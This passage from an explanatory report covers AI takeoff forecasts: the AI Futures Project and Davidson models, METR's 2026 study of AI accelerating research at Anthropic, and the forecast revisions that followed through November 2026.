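The supply of compute for experiments limits all three stages. Even when an AI can write code instantly, research still has to wait for chips to run it, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that unlimited coding labour would raise uplift only to about 15. Better taste gets around this limit because an AI with five times the taste learns five times as much from the same chips. The group therefore expects taste to drive any very fast takeoff.

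Better taste can sustain an acceleration if M is greater than β. Here β is how many tenfold increases in cumulative research effort it takes to make software 10 times as efficient, and M is how many tenfold increases in research effort the AI's better taste then provides. The median values are about 0.25 for M and 0.32 for β, so a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 2.1 times as much cumulative effort but makes research only about 1.8 times as productive. In Davidson's terms, r is M divided by β, or about 0.8.

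The group estimates β from the history of AI progress since the 2010s. For M, it combines surveys about the gap between median and top researchers with data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. Lifland said on AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how fast AI improves at research taste, so the estimate of M, the number that matters most for takeoff, relies on an analogy with those other skills.

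### Why the date moved by five years

With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model reaches a superhuman coder in January 2027. This is a single run, so its date differs from the August 2027 median of the full set of simulations. The new model, run the same way, gets there in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides up the difference roughly as follows:

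| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research, and less uplift from early AI | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |

The first row corrects a mistake in the old timelines model, which left out diminishing returns and assumed that an AI with an uplift of two would permanently double the pace of software progress. The takeoff forecast avoided this error because its human-only times already allowed for research getting harder. The old model also overestimated uplift before the superhuman coder, and the bug that titotal found caused about half of the excess.

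The third row reflects limits on money, chips and hiring. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the new model's compute projection after 2030 with growth that slows from 100% a year to 25% a year by 2058.

Most of the five years therefore came from changes to the model rather than from slower AI progress than expected. About 0.6 years of the second row came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming an exponential trend moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if horizons keep doubling every four months.

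Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, because mistakes in the old model had made its forecast too early and because the new model leaves out possible shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

### A slower takeoff, with a fast minority

The two models also differ on what happens once AI does all the research. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, each doubling of uplift takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if better taste is the only source of progress. If the first doubling took six months, the fourth would take about two months in the old model and more than 10 in the new one.

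The new model's simulations vary widely around the median. Doublings still get faster in 38% of them, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. These cases are more common when AI arrives early. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than AI 2027's median. Davidson's model has the opposite pattern if the training requirement stays fixed. In the AI Futures Model, coding and taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together, so early arrival suggests that later progress will be fast too. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He suggested that if AI arrives late, companies will have built up so many chips by then that takeoff could be extremely fast.

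AI can still reach superintelligence in the new model as doublings slow, because the new model, unlike the old one, lets the company's compute keep growing. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures better chips, which Davidson had included from the start.

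## 2026: the forecasts against measured progress

### Faster inputs

Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. With the newer data that the AI Futures Project cites, the Full Takeoff Model's date moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly 7 to 13 years earlier. By Davidson's estimate, faster software progress would account for only 2 to 5 of those years. The rest must come from faster growth in compute, or from algorithms improving even faster than that estimate assumed.

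Recent progress has relied less on ever larger training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because companies disclose so little about training. Forecasting models based on effective compute can account for this kind of progress, but the dates they forecast then depend mostly on software efficiency, which is harder to measure than chips or spending.

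METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model has a median date of late 2032 for AI doing over 99% of AI R&D. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. GATE's default settings cap software gains at 10,000-fold, which excludes much of that range.

### A year of revised forecasts

In a February review, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events in 2025 with the *AI 2027* scenario. Overall, the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

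| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion company valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging within categories first, which they thought fairer than counting every prediction equally. Counting them equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI R&D uplift was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025.

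*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of its takeoff year. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months would take 32, which puts the start of takeoff in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July, newer data had raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

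In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also became about a year and a half earlier.

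Most of the reasons concerned METR's time horizons. METR had revised its test suite, new models had kept up the fast trend, and the forecasters now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under exponential growth, that change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a good part of his shift came from his revised view of what an AC requires.

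This uncertainty about the target led the group to look for other measures. In August it added two, coding uplift and company revenue, and gave coding uplift the most weight. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the amount of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

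log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. It can use revenue as the measure instead, by extrapolating the relationship between a company's revenue and the capability of its models.

Coding uplift has a clearer target than time horizons, but its current value is harder to measure. Reported uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. An earlier METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low. The August version of the forecasting model also accounted for the time it takes to train new AI models with better algorithms, which slowed takeoff somewhat. Overall, the group's forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

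### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

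METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

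Other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are starting to max out the benchmarks.

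METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed when progress first accelerated in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

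Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. Some public evidence supports the rise in benchmark scores, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on METR's judgement.

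Critics focused on whether progress had sped up continuously or jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos combined with growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

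nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, raised a deeper objection in November 2026. OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Its speed-up might therefore be the same one-time gain from a new training method, arriving a year later.

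This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view of what keeps progress fast now, and public evidence can't settle the disagreement. Future scores could help, because a one-time gain should leave Anthropic's progress steady at its new rate, while growing help from AI should keep speeding it up.

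### From doubled progress to tenfold researcher speed

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The calculation has three steps:

- **From all progress to software.** If training compute grows no faster than before, software must supply the whole speed-up. Suppose that software used to provide half of all progress. Doubling the total then requires software to improve three times as fast. If it provided two-thirds, the answer is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
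- **From software to labour.** Like Davidson and Houlden, Cotra gives labour and compute for experiments equal weight. The two combine by multiplication, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
- **From the start of the speed-up to now.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI must help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the required speed-up at about 10.

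A speed-up of 10 here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The agreement between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour counted for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, the range after the second step would be about 3 to 5. With the weights reversed, it would be 8 to 27. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the gap between Anthropic's surveys and METR's earlier measurements suggests.

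A separate calculation by Kwa (2026), also at METR, gives a lower minimum. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, judging that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

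### The November forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project revised its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9 gives the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). The group put this speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, though in August it had found uplift well behind schedule. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

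All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
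| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well but are not independent, because all the methods use evidence about Anthropic, and several use the same METR estimate or reports from the company's staff. The straight-line method is the most useful check on nostalgebraist's objection, because it assumes no further acceleration from automation. Even a one-time gain could lead to an early SAR if the faster pace continues and research taste keeps up with it.

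The February date is the least secure. With Kokotajlo's settings, filtering keeps fewer than one simulation in 25, all with unusual combinations of parameters. If the model underestimated the speed-up because its equations are wrong, the remaining simulations may predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the underestimate but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth.

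The estimate of AI's contribution also depends on the starting figure. Applying METR's 80% to the all-developer estimate of 1.4 gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who had reviewed GATE, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this figure would put AI's contribution at the top of his range instead of far above it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

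Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon.

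### Davidson's more cautious reading

The date of full automation doesn't determine what happens afterwards, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two questions separately. He updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI R&D because AI was already helping researchers more, and improving faster, than he had expected. He updated only moderately towards a software intelligence explosion.

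Davidson divides the feedback loop behind such an explosion into three links and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, and he would have expected far less extra labour from that.
- **More labour produces more research.** This link seems only slightly stronger. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without more compute. But compute could still cap research at several times today's pace.
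- **More research produces better AI.** Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger, since some of the acceleration probably came from improvements being easier to find than he had thought.

The third link corresponds most closely to the returns to research, r, in Davidson's earlier models. The less AI contributed to the acceleration, the higher estimates of r should be, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster. nostalgebraist's explanation would therefore weaken the evidence for the first link but strengthen it for the third.

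Davidson's caution matters most for the second link. In a version posted six days earlier, he wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. In the later version, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme ones. In both, he also raised the possibility that some algorithms work only at larger scales, so developers cannot find or use them without bigger training runs. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

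Davidson concludes that progress may or may not accelerate after full automation, and describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project seems to be. He still expects AI progress to become much faster once AI does all the research, even if it never accelerates after that.
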